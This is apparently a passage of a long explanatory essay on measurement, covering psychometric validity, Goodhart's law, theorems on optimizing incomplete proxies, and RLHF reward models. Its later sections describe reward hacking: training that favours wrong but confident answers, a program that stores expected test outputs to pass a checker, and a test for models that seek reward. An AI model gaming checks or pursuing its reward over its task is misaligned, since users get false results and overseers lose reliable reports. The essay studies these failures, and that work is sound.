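All three tetrad products are .45 × .45, so a one-factor model fits perfectly, with a loading of about .67 for each questionnaire. Four-fifths of the factor's variance comes from the wish to look good, though a psychologist might well call the factor honesty.

Adding more questionnaires of this kind would not solve the problem. A single questionnaire correlates .30 with honesty, and the average of four correlates about .39. No matter how many the psychologist adds, the average cannot correlate more than .45 with honesty, because averaging removes only the errors that the questionnaires do not share. AI developers would face the same kind of limit if they averaged reward models that shared a fault.

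Even adding a good measure that isn't a questionnaire may not reveal the bias. Suppose an experimenter leaves wallets where people will find them, and returning them has a loading of .7 on honesty and 0 on looking good. This measure correlates .7 × .3 = .21 with each questionnaire. One factor still fits all five measures perfectly, but the wallet test's loading on it is only .31. The wallet test is the best measure of honesty but has the lowest loading, so a psychologist who wanted a more consistent test might drop it.

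A second good measure from outside would expose the problem. If another behavioural test also has a loading of .7, the two behavioural tests correlate .49 with each other but only .21 with the questionnaires. The tetrad products are then .45 × .49 = .2205 and .21 × .21 = .0441, which rules out a single factor. The psychologist could not tell from the figures alone which group of measures was about honesty, and would also need to know something about how people behave when they fill in a questionnaire or find a wallet. This is why Campbell and Fiske asked for methods as different as possible, and for more than one trait.

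### A latent variable that any model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) present a result in probability theory about a similar structure. They ask when two people, or a person and an AI system, can translate each other's concepts if they make the same predictions but explain them with different unobserved variables. They cite the choice of factor models in psychology as one of the questions that motivated their work.

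For two observations, X₁ and X₂, they call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy.* Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to meeting both conditions. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once we know it, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about the other.

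Suppose Alice's model of the gas contains temperature, while Bob's uses another variable that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must contain anything X₁ and X₂ have in common, or the two would still be related once his variable was known. Temperature can be worked out from either portion, so it is something they have in common, and it must be possible to calculate it from Bob's variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent can be calculated from every such variable if, and only if, her latent is natural. The "only if" part follows because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable.

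Mediation resembles the factor model's assumption of uncorrelated errors, but a typical factor fails the redundancy condition. In the anger example, even the best measure, with a loading of .8, leaves 36 per cent of the factor's variance unexplained. A weaker version of redundancy, for more than two observations, requires only that the rest still determine the latent when any one is dropped. The four anger measures fail this too, because the best estimate from all four accounts for only about 78 per cent of the factor's variance, and this falls to 65 per cent without the best measure.

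A long test can come much closer. With 100 items that each have a loading of .6, the best estimate accounts for about 98 per cent of the factor's variance, and dropping any one item makes almost no difference. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell describe 1,000 rolls of a biased die, where any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. They recommend treating the rolls as two groups of 500, because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observations grows.

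The two models are similar in form. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows when a variable can be translated between models, but not whether that variable is the one anyone wanted to measure. A hundred of the honesty questionnaires would have an approximately natural latent, but it would be the same mixture of one part honesty to four parts wanting to look good. Natural latents also do not always exist. For example, two single flips of a coin are far too few to determine its bias.

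### Choosing and pricing the same gambles

Preferences seem easy to measure in more than one way. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two gambles, or ask for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Whichever gamble the person prefers should be chosen and should also get the higher price. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that this often fails for pairs such as these:

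| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 to win $4 | 1/36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 to win $16 | 25/36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor experimental design caused the effect, and in 1979 they tried to make it disappear. They expected people to answer more carefully when playing for real money. Participants who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time without real money and 70 per cent of the time with it. Those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 11 per cent of the time without real money and 13 per cent with it. Careless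 answers should have produced more similar rates in both directions, so at least one of the two methods, choosing or pricing, seems to have been biased.

Campbell and Fiske write that when two methods of measuring a trait give conflicting results, both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tried to separate explanations of this kind by also having people choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. Someone who prices the long shot at $6 but would rather have $4 in cash than play it has priced it too high. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals. Only about a tenth came from people whose choices were circular and so fit no consistent ranking. People probably overprice the long shot because having to answer in dollars makes them give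 more weight to the dollars they could win.

This shows how useful converging operations can be, since the extra procedure narrowed down what had gone wrong. But taking cash instead of a gamble is also a choice, so the new procedure shares a method with one of the two it was supposed to test. The results show that prices are inconsistent with choices in a particular way. Concluding that the prices are wrong requires assuming that choices are the better guide to what people prefer. As with the brain-damaged rats that ate more but worked less for food, it was easier to find the disagreement than to decide which measure to believe.

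### Thousands of measures, most of them hardly used

Campbell and Fiske hoped that psychologists would compare several measures of each construct and discard the bad ones. *A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025) examined two American Psychological Association databases covering 30 years of research. It found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and use most of the measures very few times. It also found that the field was becoming more fragmented, with no movement towards common standards.

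An online supplement to *A Fragmented Field* expresses the fragmentation as a single number. If p_i is measure i's share of all recorded uses, the index is

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

D is the number of equally popular measures that would produce the same spread. Four measures with equal shares give D = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 per cent of the uses and the others for 1 per cent each, D is about 1.2. D is 1,626 for psychology as a whole, 919 for personality and social psychology, 499 for health and clinical psychology, and 132 for cognitive psychology.

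Names do not reliably show what these measures have in common. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Other tests measure the same thing under different names. Researchers also drop items from a scale or score it differently without changing its name. This is close to the opposite of what Bridgman wanted, which was a separate name for each operation. Elson and colleagues want journals to require authors to give evidence that a new measure does not duplicate an old one and to justify any changes to existing measures.

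In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) reply that there are often good reasons for a new measure. A questionnaire may need different wording for another language or age group. Psychologists have several theories of psychopathy, and each may need its own test. Repeating a finding with a different measure is also a good way to check that the finding does not depend on the original measure. Their best example is general mental ability, for which psychologists have produced very many tests. The tests agree well with one another, and this agreement is the main evidence that they measure something in common.

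The example supports Iliescu and colleagues' point about variety, but it depends on psychologists having given many of these tests to the same people. A measure that appears in one or two studies has probably been compared with few others this way. The number of measures therefore matters less than how many of them researchers have compared, and most seem to have been compared with very few others. Iliescu and colleagues accept that unjustified variation is harmful, and they support Elson and colleagues' proposal for an open repository of measures, which would make comparisons easier.

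### Whether agreement can replace a theory

Some critics think that psychologists who do construct validation are asking the wrong question. In 2009, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and several colleagues proposed replacing construct validity with Borsboom's simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if it measures that attribute. The attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone cannot establish this. A bathroom scale's readings correlate strongly with children's heights, but the scale does not measure height. Psychology also has few laws firm enough to form the kind of network that Cronbach and Meehl described.

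Borsboom's definition explains why the honesty questionnaires are poor tests even though they agree. It also makes experiments more important, because changing an attribute and seeing whether the scores change is better evidence of a cause than a correlation. But it offers no new way to find out whether a test is valid when nobody can change or observe the attribute directly. Psychologists would still need much of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, even if they stopped calling it construct validity.

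In 2016, the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron made a different criticism, that psychologists use construct validation to avoid theory. Their main example was research on well-being. A researcher shows that a new life-satisfaction questionnaire correlates with older questionnaires, and as expected with health and income, and then calls it a valid measure of well-being. But philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of satisfaction, pleasure, or something else, such as having good relationships and using one's abilities. Someone who has lowered their expectations after years of hardship may be quite satisfied and still be doing badly. Correlations among satisfaction questionnaires cannot show whether that person's high score correctly measures their well-being, because the answer depends on what well-being is.

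## How optimizing a proxy separates it from its target

Psychologists who compare a questionnaire with other measures usually assume that nobody is trying to raise the scores. Once someone tries to raise them, the measures can stop agreeing, even if the earlier agreement was real. An economist and a psychologist each described this problem in the 1970s, and later researchers identified several ways it happens.

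### Monetary targets and test scores

In the 1970s several central banks set targets for measures of the money supply because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down. In recollections on the web page *goodharts law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart says he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Some weakening did not surprise him, since the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 had disturbed the whole economy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He intended this as a throwaway line, but it became known as Goodhart's law.

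*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that Goodhart's law concerns relationships that are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her claim is stronger than that of Goodhart, who described only a tendency.

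The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, stated a similar law about social indicators. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost this value when high scores became the purpose of the teaching.

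Campbell also criticized "definitional operationism", in which a single procedure defines a concept. In 1969 he recommended using several imperfect measures with different faults. If achievement were defined as the test score, the Texarkana contractors would have raised achievement, and there would be nothing to criticize. Campbell's law makes sense only if the score can misrepresent what pupils know.

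*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can separate it from its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but need different remedies.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose an employer hires by a test score U, which is the sum of an applicant's ability V and an error e, such as luck on the day:

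U = V + e.

Let V and e be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and the same variance. The employer picks someone who scored 4. Ability and luck contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so there is no reason to expect more of one than of the other. Each averages 2, and the expected ability of the person hired is half the score. In general,

expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

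If the error had only a third of the variance of ability, the expected ability would be 3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this regressional effect unavoidable, because choosing high values of an inexact measure always means choosing high errors too. The effect may have contributed to the trouble with monetary targets. If banks chose the measures whose past relationships looked strongest, some of that strength was probably luck.

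The effect is disappointing but harmless in this example. With both variances equal to 1, about one applicant in 430 scores 4 or more, and about one in 130 million scores 8 or more. Someone who scores 8 has an expected ability of 4, so selecting for higher scores still finds abler people. Strathern's saying is still partly true, because score and ability correlate .71 among all applicants but only about .27 among those who score at least 4, so the test ranks the top scorers poorly.

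In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it benign when the correlation among the selected cases falls towards zero while the target keeps rising. They prove that this also happens when the target and error are normally distributed and depend on each other, provided that the target varies more than the error. Without this condition, a strong enough negative relationship between the error and the target can make the target fall as the proxy rises. If the variances of V and e are 1 and 4 and their covariance is −1.5, for example, expected V falls by 0.25 for each one-point increase in U. But U and V would then be negatively correlated before any optimization, so a simple check of past data would show that U was a bad proxy.

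### Errors with heavy tails

The employer's search works because extreme luck is very rare when luck is normally distributed. An applicant with an ability of 2 needs luck of at least 2 to reach a score of 4, while one with an ability of 0 needs luck of at least 4. If luck has a variance of 1, the abler applicant is about 700 times as likely to score at least 4, and about 80 million times as likely to score at least 10. A high score is therefore strong evidence of ability.

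Now suppose the error exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³. This is a *power law*, a common kind of *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much less so than under a normal distribution. At a threshold of 4, the applicant with an ability of 2 is only 8 times as likely to pass as the one with an ability of 0. At a threshold of 100, the more able applicant needs an error above 98 and the other needs one above 100, so the ratio falls to (100/98)³, or about 1.06. Nearly everyone who scores above 100 does so through luck, so a score that high is almost no evidence of ability.

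Suppose a proxy score U is the sum of the true value V and an independent error e, and only cases with U above some threshold are selected. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if e has a well-behaved heavy tail and extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme values of e, the expected V of the selected cases returns to the average of all cases as the threshold rises without limit. An employer who hires only the very highest scorers then does no better than one who hires at random. If e has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, expected V instead rises without limit.

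Moderate selection on a proxy can improve the target even when extreme selection erases the gain. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a proxy whose power-law error is so small that the two correlate above .9999. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected target first rises close to 1, then drops sharply to 0.5, the average with no selection. They estimate that with a correlation of .99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can already be counterproductive.

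This estimate does not apply to every heavy-tailed error. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the target a power-law distribution too, but with rarer extremes than the error's, the decline began only around the top one in four million. When extremes were more common in the target than in the error, the highest proxy scores became an excellent guide to the target. An overall correlation is therefore weak evidence about the effects of strict selection, and people have the least data on the rare cases that matter most.

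If the error is independent of the target, strict selection can eliminate the improvement in the expected target but cannot make it worse than random choice would, because higher ability never reduces an applicant's chance of passing. Selection can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but has a heavier tail where the target is worse. Selecting for ever higher values of the proxy then lowers the expected target without limit.

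Dependence between the error and the target can also cause trouble when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues imagine a target with a standard normal distribution and a proxy that is exact when the target is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the proxy has a normal error with a variance of 4. A very high proxy value is therefore far more likely to come from a mediocre case with a large error than from an extreme one. As the threshold rises, the expected target should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because cases near 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. It goes no higher than 1, even though the target has no upper limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which a lighter-tailed error did more damage, because large errors went with low target values.

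### States nobody has tested

The calculations above assume that one rule relates proxy and target everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism occurs when optimization reaches states in which a relationship learned elsewhere no longer holds. One cause is a model that was too simple but fitted the available data. Suppose a farmer's profit is

x − x²/100,

where x is the amount of fertilizer in some unit, and the farmer has only ever used between 0 and 5 units. At 5 units the profit is 4.75, so "more fertilizer, more profit" fits all the records well. At 50 units profit reaches its maximum of 25, at 100 it is back to zero, and at 200 the farmer loses 200.

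The relationship between a proxy and its target can also change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Records from ordinary days would show that measured wind speed predicts damage well, but this relationship would fail in a severe storm.

Bridgman's warning about extending physical concepts to untested conditions also applies to proxies. Comparing a proxy with its target in familiar conditions doesn't show how closely they will match in the conditions an optimizer will reach.

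Optimization adds a difficulty that Bridgman did not face. Wedgwood used his clay scale in the furnace because he fired pots there, and the scale's error at those temperatures did not influence where he took readings. An optimizer moves to a state because the proxy is high there, so it tends to find states that the proxy overrates. Bridgman could use his manganin coil with some confidence in the range where he had checked it against another gauge. But if someone corrects a proxy in the states an optimizer has reached, the optimizer may move to other states where the corrected proxy is wrong in a new way.

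### Changing causes instead of choosing cases

An employer who selects people with high scores does not change their abilities. In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism, someone acts to change a score, which may break the connection between the score and its target. For example, an infection raises a patient's body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. If a nurse gives the patient iced water, only the reading changes, whereas a fever-reducing drug lowers the body temperature itself but may leave the infection in place. After either intervention, low readings no longer show which patients are free of infection, although they did before.

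A proxy and its target may also be correlated because they share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two tests whose scores agree partly because both reward general skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains every pupil in that skill, the remaining differences in scores have other causes, and the two tests will probably agree less. The pupils may be no worse off, but the teacher can't predict their scores on one test as well from their scores on the other.

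These failures can happen even when everyone understands the original relationship. A company may know how wind speed varies across a plain and build windmills in the best places. If it builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind, and its map of wind speeds becomes outdated. The company needed to know how the windmills would change the wind, which it could not have learned from more data collected before building them.

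### Other people's goals

The Texarkana contractors had their own goal, which was to be paid. Manheim and Garrabrant call such failures adversarial and divide them by whether the person who set the measure also offered an incentive. Their example with an incentive is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them.

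People who are not rewarded for raising a measure can also exploit it. Suppose a foundation awards grants by a score that reflects the quality of an application but also, by accident, its length. An official who screens the applications wants the money to go to their home town, so they discard long applications from outsiders and short ones from townspeople. Length now correlates with living in the town, although it did not before. When the foundation picks the highest scores, it favours long applications and therefore the town, even though the official has not altered any scores.

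This mechanism depends on someone knowing what the measure is. An error that has been harmless for years can become harmful soon after an opponent discovers it, so a measure's good record is weaker evidence of its reliability here than when its errors are random.

### Features missing from the proxy

A proxy can be perfectly accurate about everything it covers and still leave out something people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case by describing the world as a list of features, each of which people want more of. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and a resource constraint prevents them from all increasing indefinitely. The proxy depends on only some of the features. They prove that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value.

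The proof is short:

1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some omitted feature is above its minimum.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy does not depend on it, so the proxy stays the same, and the change frees some resources.
3. Use those resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy goes up.
4. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, which contradicts the first step.

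Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose that nothing can fall below zero and that the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Revenue and engagement can rise to about 3.7 each without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, the system can raise them only by lowering diversity and well-being, and it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1.

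The theorem assumes that the proxy always increases when one of its own features does, and that the omitted features use resources that the proxy's features could use instead. If keeping the air clean used no resources that a factory could turn into output, the proof would give no reason to expect the air to get worse. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer can change every feature and continues until the proxy reaches its maximum. It does not show how long this takes.

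### One proxy from two starting points

A state with every omitted feature at its minimum sounds terrible, but it may be better than the state before optimization. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows this with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them by

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

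The best affordable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Now start at (3, 3) and maximize x, giving up y only when necessary:

| | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Use the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Reduce y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Reduce y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Reduce y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Optimizing the proxy raises true value at first but then lowers it to about 4.25, well below its starting value of 6. The last step lowers y by a whole unit to raise x by less than a tenth of a unit.

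If the process starts at (2, 2), true value is 4. Spare resources let x rise to 4 while y stays at 2, which raises true value to 6. The remaining steps are the same as before, and true value ends at 4.25. The proxy, the limit and the final state are also the same, but this time optimization leaves people slightly better off, though they would have been much better off if it had stopped when true value was 6.

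### Neth's objections and replacement conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that optimizing an incomplete proxy can eventually push true value below any given level. This requires a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every level of true value, the set of states that reach that level within the cost limit, ignoring the features' lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. A large enough change to the world then always either exceeds the cost limit or brings true value below that level. The result also requires an omitted feature that can fall far enough. If beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10, maximizing x would end with x at about 4.32 and a true value of about −5.7.

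Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. In the example, it holds whichever starting point one chooses, yet optimizing from (2, 2) does no net harm because the lower bound on y prevents the disaster. The theorem shows what would happen if the bound were low enough, but in a real case it might not be.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of true value with a minimum. Neth replaces x + y with

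1/(1 + e^−(x + y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. Starting from (3, 3), maximizing x still ends in a worse state, but Compactness now fails, because every affordable state has a value above 0, including states with y as low as one likes. This objection does not affect the theorem itself, which is about losses without limit, and a value with a minimum cannot have those. It does show that Compactness is not what makes ordinary proxy failures happen.

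Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance.* In every affordable state where true value is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance.* Some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, full optimization of the proxy never reaches the best state, because it leaves all the omitted features at their minimum. Neth's example meets this condition, since the best state has y at 3.32. Under Actual Balance, full optimization also ends in a worse state than the present one. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the true value is 6, because no state without beauty has a true value above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the true value is only 4.

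Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but stricter than necessary. Suppose a town has two hospitals and the proxy counts neither. Closing either one might be worthwhile if the town spent the savings well, so neither hospital meets the condition. Closing both could still be a disaster, and the proxy would lead to both being closed. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, harm follows if every state with all the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the present.

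### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

Maximizing a proxy can also maximize its target. Neth gives an example in which true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Each unit of y adds twice as much value as the unit of x it replaces, so if neither feature can be negative, the best state has 5 units of y and no x. Maximizing the proxy produces the same state, so omitting x from the proxy does no harm here.

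More often, a proxy is useful for a while, or from a poor enough starting point. Neth compares the value lost by using the proxy with the value given up to get a better measure. In the example with happiness and beauty, the best state is worth about 2.4 more than the state that maximizing x produces. Finding out how to maximize true value is worthwhile if it gives up less than that. If it gives up more, and the process starts at (2, 2), maximizing the proxy is better than doing nothing.

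Another remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing the omitted features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a suitable proxy then rises and falls exactly with true value. From (3, 3), with y held at 3, x can rise only to 3.58, so true value ends at 6.58 instead of 4.25. They also show that people can reach the best state by repeatedly changing which features the proxy includes while the other features stay fixed. Neth objects that both remedies require people to monitor features they probably left out because they could not measure them. Changing the proxy in the right way also requires knowing how much each feature contributes to true value.

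Neth more modestly suggests optimizing until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. People may be able to tell that life is getting worse even if they can't measure by how much. But the damage may appear late, and it may be hard to tell whether the optimizer or something else caused it.

Another option is to limit the optimizer's abilities. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large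 amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities to the right degree avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. They assume that pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than doing nothing, which is plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world but much less so for one that can only put a list in order.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing a general-purpose AI system becomes harmful, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimize. They also think that serious harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization. The mathematics supports this second claim less, because the outcome depends on how errors are distributed and what the proxy omits, and not knowing these is no evidence that they are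 unfavorable. The first claim is easier to accept. In Neth's example, starting from (3, 3), true value begins to fall when x passes 3.58, but someone who could measure only x would see x rising both before and after that point.

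## Measured objectives in AI training

Checking whether an AI assistant's answers are helpful and accurate takes careful human work. OpenAI explains that developers therefore use a reward model's predictions of human judgements as a proxy.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw measurement is usually a choice. A person sees two answers to the same request, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and developers adjust the model until the formula

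P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If a scores one point more than b, its chance is 73 per cent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 per cent. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

The score is a latent variable, like the factors psychologists estimate, and it relies on an assumption about how people choose. If a beats b 73 per cent of the time and b beats c 73 per cent of the time, the scores imply that a beats c 88 per cent of the time, whether or not the judges choose that way. The score also depends on the procedure. People sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, and they might also rank answers differently if they marked them out of ten instead of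 comparing them. If the judges tend to pick longer answers, the score will rise with length, whatever the developers mean by "helpful".

Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability that the system gives answer y before training and π(y) the probability afterwards, training tries to maximize

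average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the trained system gives. It is zero if π and π₀ are the same, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

### What enters a training update

This objective has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Real training only approaches it in small steps, but the solution shows where training is heading. Suppose a system can answer a question in three ways, and its reward model has learned to favour long, confident answers:

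| Answer | Score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0 | 50% | 27% | 2% |
| Correct and padded | 1 | 30% | 44% | 59% |
| Wrong but confident | 1 | 20% | 29% | 39% |

With the weaker penalty, the share of wrong answers nearly doubles. The ratio of padded to wrong answers stays at three to two throughout, because both have the same score and the formula has no term for correctness.

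The developers may well take the provisional reading, regarding the score as rough evidence of helpfulness. If they notice the wrong answers, they can collect more comparisons and fit a better reward model. Until they do, training proceeds exactly as it would if "helpful" meant a high score. Only the drift penalty in the objective does not come from the score, and it limits good and bad changes alike.

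A system trained to maximize a score does not necessarily adopt the score as its own goal. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI devised a test for "reward seekers", models whose goal has become whatever produces their reward instead of the task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) explains that the experimenters use synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader favors and what some other authority, such as users or the law, favors. They repeat this with versions of the model from different stages of training and track which of the two each version then tries to satisfy. When vigji tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model, the reward-seeking effect did not appear. This is one small replication on one model, but it illustrates that the strict reading describes the training procedure and not necessarily what a model learns from it.

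### Checkers and graders

For programming and mathematics, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which runs tests on a program or compares a final answer with the right one. A checker gives consistent results, but they cover only what it checks. If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three expected results and prints them will pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. In that study, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline booking tasks.

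To train a language model to write essays or give advice, developers often have another language model grade its answers against a written rubric, which works as an operational definition. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) advise economists that a language model can draft many plausible rubrics for one concept, with slightly different boundaries, and apply any of them to millions of documents. The model cannot determine which rubric suits the economist's question. Under Bridgman's rule, twenty rubrics for "helpful" would define twenty concepts, so a developer who trains on one rubric has chosen one of those concepts, perhaps without noticing.

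Developers can compare graders with one another, but raw agreement can be high by chance. Two graders who each pass 90 per cent of answers at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The papers were hand-picked to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Even perfect agreement can come from a shared fault, just as the honesty questionnaires all reflected respondents' wish to look good.

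### Whether a number can express a goal

All these faults belong to particular scores, and a better score might avoid them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who works in this field, made a general claim about scores, the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the system receives over time.

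Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what goals have to be like for this to be true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They prove that a reward of the right kind exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
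2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
4. *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

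The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that some number u measures the value of each whole history. The fifth lets u break up into separate rewards. If event t comes first and history h follows, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

so the reward for t does not depend on anything that happened before it.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Suppose someone wants variety, so they prefer salad for dinner if they had soup for lunch, and soup if they had salad. The formula would require u(salad) to be greater than u(soup) in the first case and smaller in the second. To express this preference, the reward must depend on lunch as well as dinner. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. Bowling and colleagues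 point out that this kind of failure is easy to fix by treating earlier events as part of the situation.

Goals that include a limit are harder to accommodate. A taxi company might want the shortest average journey, provided that average risk stays at or below 2 on some scale. Route A takes 30 minutes with a risk of 2, route B takes 20 minutes with a risk of 4, and route C takes 40 minutes with no risk. The company prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. But tossing a coin between B and C gives an average of 30 minutes and a risk of 2, which is allowed. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of 35 minutes, so the company now prefers the gamble that contains B, which breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals of this form do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". Companies and governments often set such limits, so this restriction on the hypothesis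 matters in practice.

When the conditions hold, the theorem shows that a suitable reward exists and provides an algorithm for constructing one. But the algorithm needs the preferences as input, which developers lack. Bowling and colleagues also extend the result to a designer who holds the goal and sends rewards to a separate system. The preferences then concern what the designer observes, so two histories that look the same to the designer must receive the same reward, even if the system solved the task in one and faked it in the other.

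### A reward model in place of people

It takes a great many human judgements to find out how far developers can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. To avoid the expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the people:

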